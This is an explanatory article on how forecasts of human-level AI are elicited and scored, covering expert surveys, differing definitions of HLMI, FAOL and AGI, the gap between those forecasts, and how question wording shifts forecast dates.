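# Timelines to human-level AI: how they are elicited, framed and evaluated

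## What does a forecast of human-level AI state?

A timeline forecast states how likely it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will have reached a given milestone by each future year. The milestone is usually some version of human-level ability, which may mean doing all the work people do, all the work people do at a computer, or one demanding job such as programming. People have made such predictions since 1950, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, treats the forecasts as one input into government planning, alongside values, budgets and tolerance for risk.

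The dates in the table below come from four projects. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It conducted the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026; the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's dates. Metaculus is a website where the public posts and revises forecasts. The AI Futures Project publishes its own staff's forecasts, which draw on a model of AI progress. The most recent are in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

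| Forecast | Date of the answers | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, in Portfolio | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| ESPAI, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Full automation of labor (FAOL): the same for every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
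| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| AI Futures, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2027, early 2029 and early 2030 (three forecasters) |
| AI Futures, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all authors) |

The forecasts in the table are for different events. An automated coder in 2029 is compatible with the full automation of labor in 2098, because AI could write software for decades before machines could replace every surgeon and electrician. Even where two rows use similar words, each project defines them in its own way. Different definitions do not explain all of the spread, though. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

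### The curve behind the date

A full forecast is a curve over years. For each year it gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year, and statisticians call this a cumulative distribution, or CDF. If T is the year of arrival, the height of the curve at year y is

F(y) = P(T ≤ y).

The curve can never fall, since a milestone that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2041. It can level off below 100%, for example at 95% if the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the milestone never arrives. The median year, which is the figure that usually appears in headlines, is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

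Suppose a respondent, Ines, is asked about HLMI at the end of 2026. She gives it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2045 and 90% by the end of 2090. Her answers imply a 40% chance that it arrives between 2031 and 2045, a 40% chance that it arrives between 2046 and 2090, and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. If we spread the probability evenly within each period, each year from 2031 to 2045 gets about 2.7%, and each year from 2046 to 2090 gets about 0.9%. So Ines thinks HLMI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2045, but she doesn't expect it to arrive in that particular year.

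Now suppose that a second respondent, Karl, gives 10% by 2042, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2050.

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2030 | 2045 | 2090 |
| Karl | 2042 | 2045 | 2050 |

A newspaper that printed only median years would report that Ines and Karl agree. But their forecasts differ for a ministry deciding whether to prepare for HLMI within four years, because Ines gives that a one-in-ten chance and Karl gives it almost none. They also differ for a pension fund with liabilities in the 2080s. Karl thinks HLMI will almost certainly have arrived by then, while Ines leaves a real chance that it won't have.

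In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues obtained a combined forecast for HLMI of 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the same curve reaches 20% by 2031 and 80% only by 2110. The forecast probability therefore takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%. For the full automation of labor, the curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, probably in large part because the analysts fitted smooth curves with long tails to people's answers.

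The median can also move a long way while the early part of the curve hardly moves. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, while the 10% point moved only from 2029 to 2027. People reported the thirteen-year change in the median, but someone who cared mainly about the risk of an early arrival had much less reason to revise their plans than that change implied.

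Because such curves have a long right-hand tail, the most likely year (the mode) usually comes before the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might come about, and many readers mistook the year in its title for the authors' central estimate. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

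### Feasibility and adoption

A forecast of human-level AI may give the date when a machine could do a job (feasibility) or the date when it actually does the job (adoption). Adoption may come many years later. In medicine, for example, hospitals first have to buy the equipment, regulators have to license it and patients have to tolerate it.

Both ESPAI questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". FAOL counts as reached once machines could be built for every occupation, even if nobody builds them. In both questions, the machines must also be cheaper than human workers. For single tasks such as folding laundry, the organisers told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year, whether or not it would want to.

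Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, but they still describe the FAOL date as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The wording of the question excludes deployment. The mistake matters because it seems to explain why the FAOL date falls more than half a century after the HLMI date, when Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

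The AI Futures milestones are also about capability, but the test is a hypothetical business decision. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder as having arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecast can come true without the company actually laying anyone off.

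Other people use "timelines" to refer to different events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), lists those in current use, including the first system with a particular capability, the first large effect on the physical world, the end of human involvement in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. One person could have a different probability curve for each event.

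Many forecasts are also conditional. For HLMI, ESPAI respondents had to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. The AI Futures forecasters assume for their August dates that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and for their November dates that nobody deliberately slows it substantially. Mowshowitz points out that a pause by companies or governments would make the dates later. Someone who thinks a long pause is likely can therefore accept the AI Futures date of 2027 and still bet against a superhuman AI researcher in that year.

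### Uncertainty and disagreement

Ines's curve is wide because she is unsure, but a group's curve can also be wide because its members are sure of different things. If a hundred people all agree that the chance of HLMI by 2045 is 50%, their average is 50%. The average is also 50% if fifty of them are certain that HLMI will have arrived by 2045 and the other fifty are certain that it will not, although nobody in this case is in doubt and half of them are wrong.

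The ESPAI curves are averages of individual curves, so their width reflects both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement between respondents. Presenting the 2023 results, AI Impacts remarked that individuals "disagreed a lot" about both HLMI and FAOL. The published charts also show a shaded 95% confidence band, which was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues caution that the band narrowed because more people responded, which made the estimate of the average more precise, and not because respondents agreed more or were more confident.

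With only three forecasters it is possible to see both things at once. These are the dates that the AI Futures staff gave for the automated coder in August 2026, from Lifland and colleagues:

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

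Their medians lie within twenty-six months of one another and their 10% points within five months, but they disagree about the chance of a long delay. Kokotajlo was 90% confident of an automated coder by spring 2030, while Lifland's 90% point was forty years later. The range from Lifland's 10% point to his 90% point is forty-three years, much wider than the gap between his median and Kokotajlo's.

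Some polls record only disagreement among respondents. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive. According to Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% answered that it already exists and 24.3% that it could appear within two years. The combined 46.6% is a share of respondents, and it would be wrong to quote it as the probability of AGI by 2028, because the figures don't show how confident any respondent was.

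A forecast also needs a date, because forecasters revise their estimates as new evidence arrives. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues wrote that their most aggressive model forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027; Lifland's median had been about 2030. Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026), so the evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures forecasters are right to move their estimates earlier, but he puts the chance of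 a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### How people make and score forecasts

People produce these curves in three main ways. Survey organisers ask a large group one set of questions, as AI Impacts did with 2,778 researchers in 2023. Forecasters on panels and platforms, such as LEAP and Metaculus, return to the same or similar questions and can change their answers as news comes in. Modellers extend a measured trend, for example in computing power or in how much AI speeds up programmers, to the level they think the milestone requires.

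The three overlap. For example, when Kokotajlo chose a growth rate for one of the AI Futures models, he picked a slower one than the survey data implied, partly because he deferred to the judgment of Lifland and another researcher. AI systems have recently begun to make forecasts too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on conventional forecasting questions, but it is still unclear how far this skill extends to less conventional ones.

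The usual measure of a forecaster's record is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gave and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²]

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

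Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a particular exam this year and a 30% chance that a particular company will release a household robot. The system passes, but the company doesn't release the robot. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the average is 0.065. If both outcomes had been reversed, the scores would have been 0.64 and 0.49, with an average of 0.565. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25, because the gap between forecast and outcome is always one half, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

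Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so bluffing and excessive caution both worsen the score she should expect. The first term also makes scores on different sets of questions hard to compare, because it is close to zero for events that are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to, and anyone can score well on those.

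A forecast can't be scored until its outcome is known, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The first point on Ines's curve can be scored at the end of 2030. If HLMI has not arrived by then, her 10% earns a score of 0.01, and someone who called it impossible gets a perfect 0. If it has arrived, she scores 0.81 and the other person scores 1. In either case, one question is far too few to distinguish skill from luck.

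## What must AI do to count as human-level?

Ines gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Her forecast can be scored only if people can tell by then whether HLMI has arrived, which depends on the definition. Forecasters have used several definitions, which differ on which human a machine has to match, how much human work it has to cover, whether physical work counts, and whether the machine also has to be cheaper than a person.

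### The main definitions

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey, uses one of the easier definitions to meet. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant a machine that matches or beats the typical person in most professions. The median answer was a 50% chance around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Because "most" means more than half, a machine could meet this definition and still be useless as a nurse, plumber or surgeon.

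AI Impacts used the same name in ESPAI but defined it much more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The only exception is for aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. Full automation of labor (FAOL) has the same conditions and exception, but applies to occupations instead of tasks. Neither definition specifies which workers the machines have to beat, so a respondent could reasonably think of the average surgeon or the best one, and of wages in Zurich or in Dhaka.

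Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), uses "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for yet another threshold, the point at which machines can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks (more than 90%) better than the median person paid to do them. So a headline such as "researchers expect HLMI by 2050" could refer to machines that can do most professions, 90% of paid tasks or every task.

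The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast from the institute's expert panel, LEAP, was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The experts' median year of 2050 is conditional on that happening. For someone who held both views, the overall probability would reach 50% only after 2050, when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

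Metaculus uses lists of tests, and a single system has to pass every test on the list. For "weakly general AI" the system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person, of the kind once used for a chatbot competition called the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on sentences that take common sense to work out what a word refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
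- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

To count as Metaculus's "first general AI system", an AI must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it. It must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, average 90% on a benchmark of exam questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. In July 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was August 2028, about four years earlier than the median for the first general system.

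A list like this is easier to check than "every task", but it can go out of date. The Loebner competition, for example, no longer runs. A model trained on much of the internet has also seen far more than ten SAT papers, so its training data could make it fail to meet the weaker question's criteria even if it gets every exam question right.

| Definition | Human standard | How much it must do | Physical work |
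|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Typical human | Most professions | Counts, but a machine could fail at it |
| HLMI, *Forecasting AI Progress* | Median person paid for the task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Counts |
| HLMI, ESPAI | "Human workers" | Every task | Counts |
| FAOL, ESPAI | "Human workers" | Every occupation | Counts |
| AGI, LEAP | Professional at the 90th percentile | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded |
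| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Set scores, including the 75th percentile of exam takers | Four tests | Excluded |
| First general AI, Metaculus | Set scores, and passing for a person | Four tests | One test, the model car |

A surgical robot that operated perfectly but cost ten times as much as a surgeon would not count towards HLMI or FAOL in ESPAI. It would count for Müller and Bostrom, who set no limit on cost, and neither do Zhang and colleagues or Metaculus. A capability can therefore exist for years before computing or robot arms become cheap enough for it to count under the ESPAI definitions.

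The definitions also differ on whether one system has to do everything. Metaculus requires a single system, integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its own exam answers. ESPAI refers to "machines", so a translation program, a self-driving lorry and thousands of other specialised devices could together achieve full automation of labor without any of them being general. The short definition in AI Impacts' glossary is "AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task", which is easier to read as one system.

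### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

The table gives the median years from all four rounds of ESPAI.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures up to 2023 are from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 are from Portfolio. Other write-ups differ slightly. Portfolio and an earlier write-up give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, probably because of rounding, since Grace and colleagues also describe that forecast as 37 years away. For the 2016 round, *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058. These differences are tiny compared with the gap between the HLMI and FAOL columns.

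The gap is in the wrong direction. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. HLMI would then imply FAOL, so for any year y

P(HLMI by y) ≤ P(FAOL by y),

and the HLMI date should be the same as the FAOL date or later. In all four rounds it was more than half a century earlier.

The organisers randomly gave each respondent either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, so no respondent contradicted herself. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first and 774 the second. Random groups of that size should hold similar views, and the gap has appeared four times, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

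The curves start much closer together. In the 2023 round, FAOL reached 10% probability in 2037, ten years after HLMI, but by 50% the gap had grown to 69 years. Part of that growth may come from extrapolation, because half of the respondents gave probabilities only for set dates. Those dates were usually no more than 50 years ahead, more than forty years short of the 2116 median. But extrapolation doesn't explain why FAOL was already behind at 10%.

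Grace and colleagues write that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the difference between their forecast dates would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently depending on how a question is put. The same survey found another large framing effect in 2023, when respondents asked to name years put HLMI 17 years away and those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is only about a quarter of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, and it doesn't show which part of the wording is responsible for that gap.

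One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption. Someone who expects a world war would have to set that expectation aside when estimating when HLMI will arrive, but could take it into account for FAOL.

We can work out how likely a disruption would have to be for this to explain the gap. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that d is the chance of a major disruption by 2037. Then

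P(FAOL by 2037) = (1 − d) × P(HLMI by 2037 if there is no disruption) + d × P(HLMI by 2037 if there is a disruption).

The left side was 10%. The HLMI curve had already reached 20% by 2031, so the first probability on the right is at least 20%. Even if a disruption made automation by 2037 impossible, (1 − d) × 20% could be at most 10%, so d would have to be at least 50%. Respondents in 2023 would have had to think that a major disruption to science within fourteen years was at least as likely as not. That is hard to believe, and they would also have had to read the clause more carefully than most people read survey instructions.

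The questions just before FAOL are a more plausible explanation. Respondents first estimated when four jobs would become automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They were then asked to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to estimate a date for that too. So they already had a very hard case in mind when they reached FAOL, which can't come before the hardest case. The HLMI question didn't prompt respondents to look for the hardest task.

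It is easy to underestimate how demanding the word "every" is, and doing so could greatly affect a forecast. Suppose there were only twenty kinds of task, each with a 90% chance of being automatable by 2060. If these chances were independent, the chance that machines could do all twenty by then would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real tasks aren't independent, since one technical advance can make many of them feasible at once, so the true chance would be higher. But a respondent who pictures a typical task will still give a much earlier date than one who pictures the last task to be automated.

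The hardest-job question can't be the whole explanation, because respondents also gave late dates for some individual jobs. In 2023, those asked about surgeons and AI researchers expected both jobs to be automated later than the other group expected HLMI. AI research is a task, or a collection of tasks, so the same contradiction appears for a single job.

Respondents may have taken a "task" to be something short and well specified, such as translating a page or folding a shirt. An "occupation" also includes deciding what to do next, dealing with colleagues and noticing that the original plan was wrong. Alternatively, they may have thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical. That could explain the late date for surgeons but not the one for AI researchers, who work mostly at a desk.

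Another result in Grace and colleagues fits the idea that people thought of tasks as narrow. The survey asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. The organisers extrapolated from the answers that the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. An area such as speech recognition consists of fairly well-defined technical problems, and the HLMI respondents may have had similar problems in mind.

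Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and estimated when workers would actually be replaced, the same mistake Sarma and colleagues made. This mistake is easier to make with a phrase like "full automation of labor" than with "high-level machine intelligence".

I think the narrow reading of "task" is the most convincing of these explanations, and that the hardest-job question adds to its effect. A future survey could test this by giving a random half of the FAOL respondents the disruption clause and asking a random half of the HLMI respondents when AI will be able to do the hardest task they can think of. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round still say the reason for the gap is unclear.

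The safest figure to use is the one from the question closest to what the reader wants to know. A company that wants to know when AI could do the work of AI researchers shouldn't use the HLMI median, because the respondents who considered that job directly gave a later date.

### Uneven abilities

The choice of definition matters largely because AI systems are far better at some kinds of work than at others, so they reach the human standard in different jobs at different times. If a definition requires a given share of all jobs, machines meet it in the year when they have reached the human standard in that share. A higher standard, such as the top tenth of workers instead of the typical worker, makes the date for every job later.

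Suppose that an economy consists of ten occupations of equal size, and that everybody agrees on the following dates, which are invented for illustration.

| Occupation | Machines match the typical worker | Machines match the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 2025 | 2028 |
| Programmer | 2027 | 2030 |
| Accountant | 2028 | 2031 |
| Lawyer | 2029 | 2036 |
| Journalist | 2030 | 2038 |
| Economist | 2031 | 2041 |
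| Truck driver | 2033 | 2036 |
| Shop assistant | 2037 | 2042 |
| Electrician | 2046 | 2055 |
| Surgeon | 2058 | 2066 |

In this example, the earliest and latest dates for human-level AI are at least 27 years apart because the definitions differ, even though everyone agrees about the technology. Under a definition like Müller and Bostrom's, human-level AI arrives in 2031, when machines match the typical worker in six of the ten occupations. Under one like LEAP's, it arrives in 2041, when they match the top tenth of workers in all six desk jobs. If "almost all" occupations means nine out of ten, the date is 2046. If it means all ten, the date is 2058, or later if the robot surgeon is more expensive than the human one.

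Real forecasts show the same pattern. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2030 for an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours. Their median for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on earlier questions, gave medians of 2028 and 2047. So a forecaster can expect AI to do a full day's programming soon and still think human-level AI, as LEAP defines it, is decades away.

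Some researchers think that definitions like these set the bar far too high. At the start of 2026, a group of philosophers, linguists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. According to EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*, they argued that almost no human would meet the usual definitions. Even Albert Einstein and Marie Curie would fail a test that required expert knowledge in every field. The group thinks general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth across areas such as mathematics, language and science, but not perfection or the ability to do every task. They also think it doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

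The *Nature* group's argument is good against using "every task" as a test of intelligence, but weaker as an objection to forecasting HLMI or FAOL. Those definitions compare machines with the whole workforce, in which trained surgeons operate and trained electricians do the wiring. No individual could meet that standard, but a government that wants to know when people might no longer be needed for any job has to use something like it. The *Nature* group compares machines with one person at a time. Both comparisons can fairly be called "human-level", and current AI can meet the individual standard without meeting the workforce one.

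The same ambiguity affected the argument over GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already been created, according to *«AGI уже создан»*, a short item on the Russian media platform МирТесен. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, disagreed.

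Even on a single test, GPT-6 Astra got two quite different scores, depending on the software used with it. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported scores of 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

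Neither score would settle whether Astra counts as human-level under most of the definitions above. Astra can't wire a house or remove an appendix, so it is not HLMI in the ESPAI sense, however well it solves puzzles. It has a much stronger claim under the *Nature* group's standard, which the group thought earlier models had already met. Huang and Marcus probably disagree about what Astra can do, but even if they agreed on that, they could still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

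Cybernews polled 103 researchers a month after the release. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the respondents, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI already exists. Playtech reports that just over half thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and that 3.9% thought it impossible.

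With only 103 respondents, the percentages are rough. If the respondents had been a random sample of AI researchers, the 95% margin of error on 22.3% would be about eight percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 14% to 30%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, which the margin doesn't account for. About 44% of the respondents were in Europe and only 21% in North America, where most of the leading AI companies are.

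The definition also leaves open how wide "a wide range" is, and whether a system that does most intellectual tasks brilliantly and a few badly should count. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the result as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI is. Some of them seem to have read the questions loosely, since 5.9% said that superintelligence, defined as AI far better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields, already exists too. If Cybernews had asked the 23 researchers which intellectual tasks AI still can't do, their answers would show whether they think more highly of current systems than their colleagues do or only set a lower standard for AGI.

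## How much does the wording of a question change the date?

Two researchers who read the same definition of HLMI and hold the same opinion about AI can still give dates many years apart because one had to name years and the other probabilities. AI Impacts has tested this in ESPAI by asking its timing questions in two forms. A random half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities form, in which they give a year for each of three probabilities. The other half get the fixed-years form, in which they give a probability for each of three dates. Each person gets the same form throughout, to avoid confusion, and gives three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone.

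The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contains both versions of the HLMI question. All respondents read the same definition and instructions. Half then see "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?", followed by the same question for 50% and 90%. The other half see "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?", followed by 20 and 40 years. Questions about other milestones use 50 years instead of 40. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, which the organisers kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

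With either form, the respondent gives three points on a probability curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the report on the 2016 round, calls the two forms logically equivalent. If two large random groups of researchers hold similar beliefs, both forms should produce roughly the same curve.

The two question forms produced very different forecasts in 2023. The 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away (2040) for the 875 people given the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years away (2057) for the 837 given the fixed-years form. The published median of 2047 combines the two. The 17-year difference between the forms is larger than the 13-year change in the HLMI median between 2022 and 2023.

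### The contradiction in the raw answers

The figures of 17 and 34 years come from smooth curves that the analysts fitted to people's answers, so one might suspect that the fitting created the gap. But the contradiction is already there in the answers themselves. These are the medians for HLMI in 2023, from the reanalysis by AI Impacts:

| Form | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
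| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years |

In the fixed-probabilities group, the median time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, so at least half of the respondents put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50% or more. In the fixed-years group, at least half put that chance at 30% or less, and the median time to a 50% chance was 40 years.

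The same thing happens with milestones that respondents think are much closer or much further away. For retail salespeople, the median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance of automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. For full automation of labor, the fixed-years group gave a median chance of 10% within 50 years, while the fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance at 40 years and a 50% chance at 70.

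The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that the form affected answers to all their prediction questions, and they saw an effect in pilot studies before the survey too. Their regression, which adjusts for respondents' region, gender, seniority and citations, implies that people given the fixed-probabilities form predicted HLMI about 29% sooner. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 1% to 49%.

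The bias has gone the same way each time, so it distorts comparisons between rounds less than it distorts any single date. Grace and colleagues checked the change from 2022 to 2023 using only people who were given the fixed-probabilities form. After they excluded the most extreme answers, the average time to a 50% chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% range of roughly 8 to 17 years. Respondents therefore did expect HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, although it is unclear whether their answers imply a date of 2040 or 2057.

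Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates. In 2016 Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" on this in the forecasting literature, and it is too early to score the HLMI forecasts. Grace and colleagues noted that other recent surveys of HLMI had used the fixed-probabilities form, while psychologists who study forecasting tend to use fixed values. Those older surveys therefore differ from ESPAI's combined median in form as well as year, and they used the form that produced earlier dates in ESPAI.

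### Possible causes

ESPAI shows that the form of a question affects the answers, but not why, because the organisers changed the whole form at once. Several explanations are plausible, and some fit the answers better than others.

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or started from. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment with almost the same design as ESPAI's, but about facts such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of exceeding the true figure. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds. If the two methods were equivalent, the second group should have answered 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, a probability of 75% instead of 90%.

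Tversky and Kahneman thought that people asked for a probability start from even odds, or from the value in the question, and adjust too little. They also checked the answers against the truth. The first group was overconfident, since events it gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

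A pull towards even odds explains only part of the ESPAI result. Straight lines drawn between the fixed-probabilities medians for HLMI give a chance of about 23% within 10 years and 77% within 40, while the fixed-years medians were 10% and 50%. Tversky and Kahneman would predict the lower figure at 40 years, because 50% is closer to even odds than 77%, but not the one at 10 years, because 10% is further from even odds than 23%. Something else must have lowered the answers for the near date.

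Respondents may also have anchored on the dates they were shown. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might take them as a hint about the sensible range and spread their probabilities evenly across it. Respondents don't do this for every milestone, since their median answers for full automation of labor were 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. Researchers could test for anchoring directly by asking some people about 10, 20 and 40 years and others about 20, 50 and 100, then comparing the two groups' answers for 20 years.

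A more dramatic example of numbers in a question affecting forecasts about AI concerns risk rather than dates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking the question. The group with the lower estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Since both the examples and the answer format changed, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect was anchoring. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on ESPAI's methods adds that the result has only been observed once.

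The fixed-probabilities form also assumes that the chance of HLMI will eventually reach 90%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives has no correct year to give. The organisers accepted "never" as a typed answer, and in 2023 they counted it as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, which is what four such entries among 875 people would produce. So hardly anyone used this option, and some doubters may have entered an ordinary number instead. This problem can't explain why the groups also differ at the 10% point, because only someone at least 90% sure that HLMI will never arrive would have no year to give there.

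Reluctance to write down distant years would also explain the direction of the effect, since typing "150" into a box may feel stranger than typing "20%" next to a date someone else has chosen. Two results count against this explanation. Respondents were willing to name distant years for full automation of labor, where their median for a 50% chance was 70 years and 15% of them gave 200 years or more. The effect also appears for retail salespeople, where hardly anyone with the fixed-probabilities form gave more than 20 years for a 50% chance.

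Rounding is a weaker explanation. Every median in the table is a round number, and someone whose estimate is 24 years may well write 20 or 25. But rounding can move an answer in either direction, and turning 17 years into 34 would take a lot of rounding in the same direction. Rounding may still make the gap between the raw medians look cleaner than it is.

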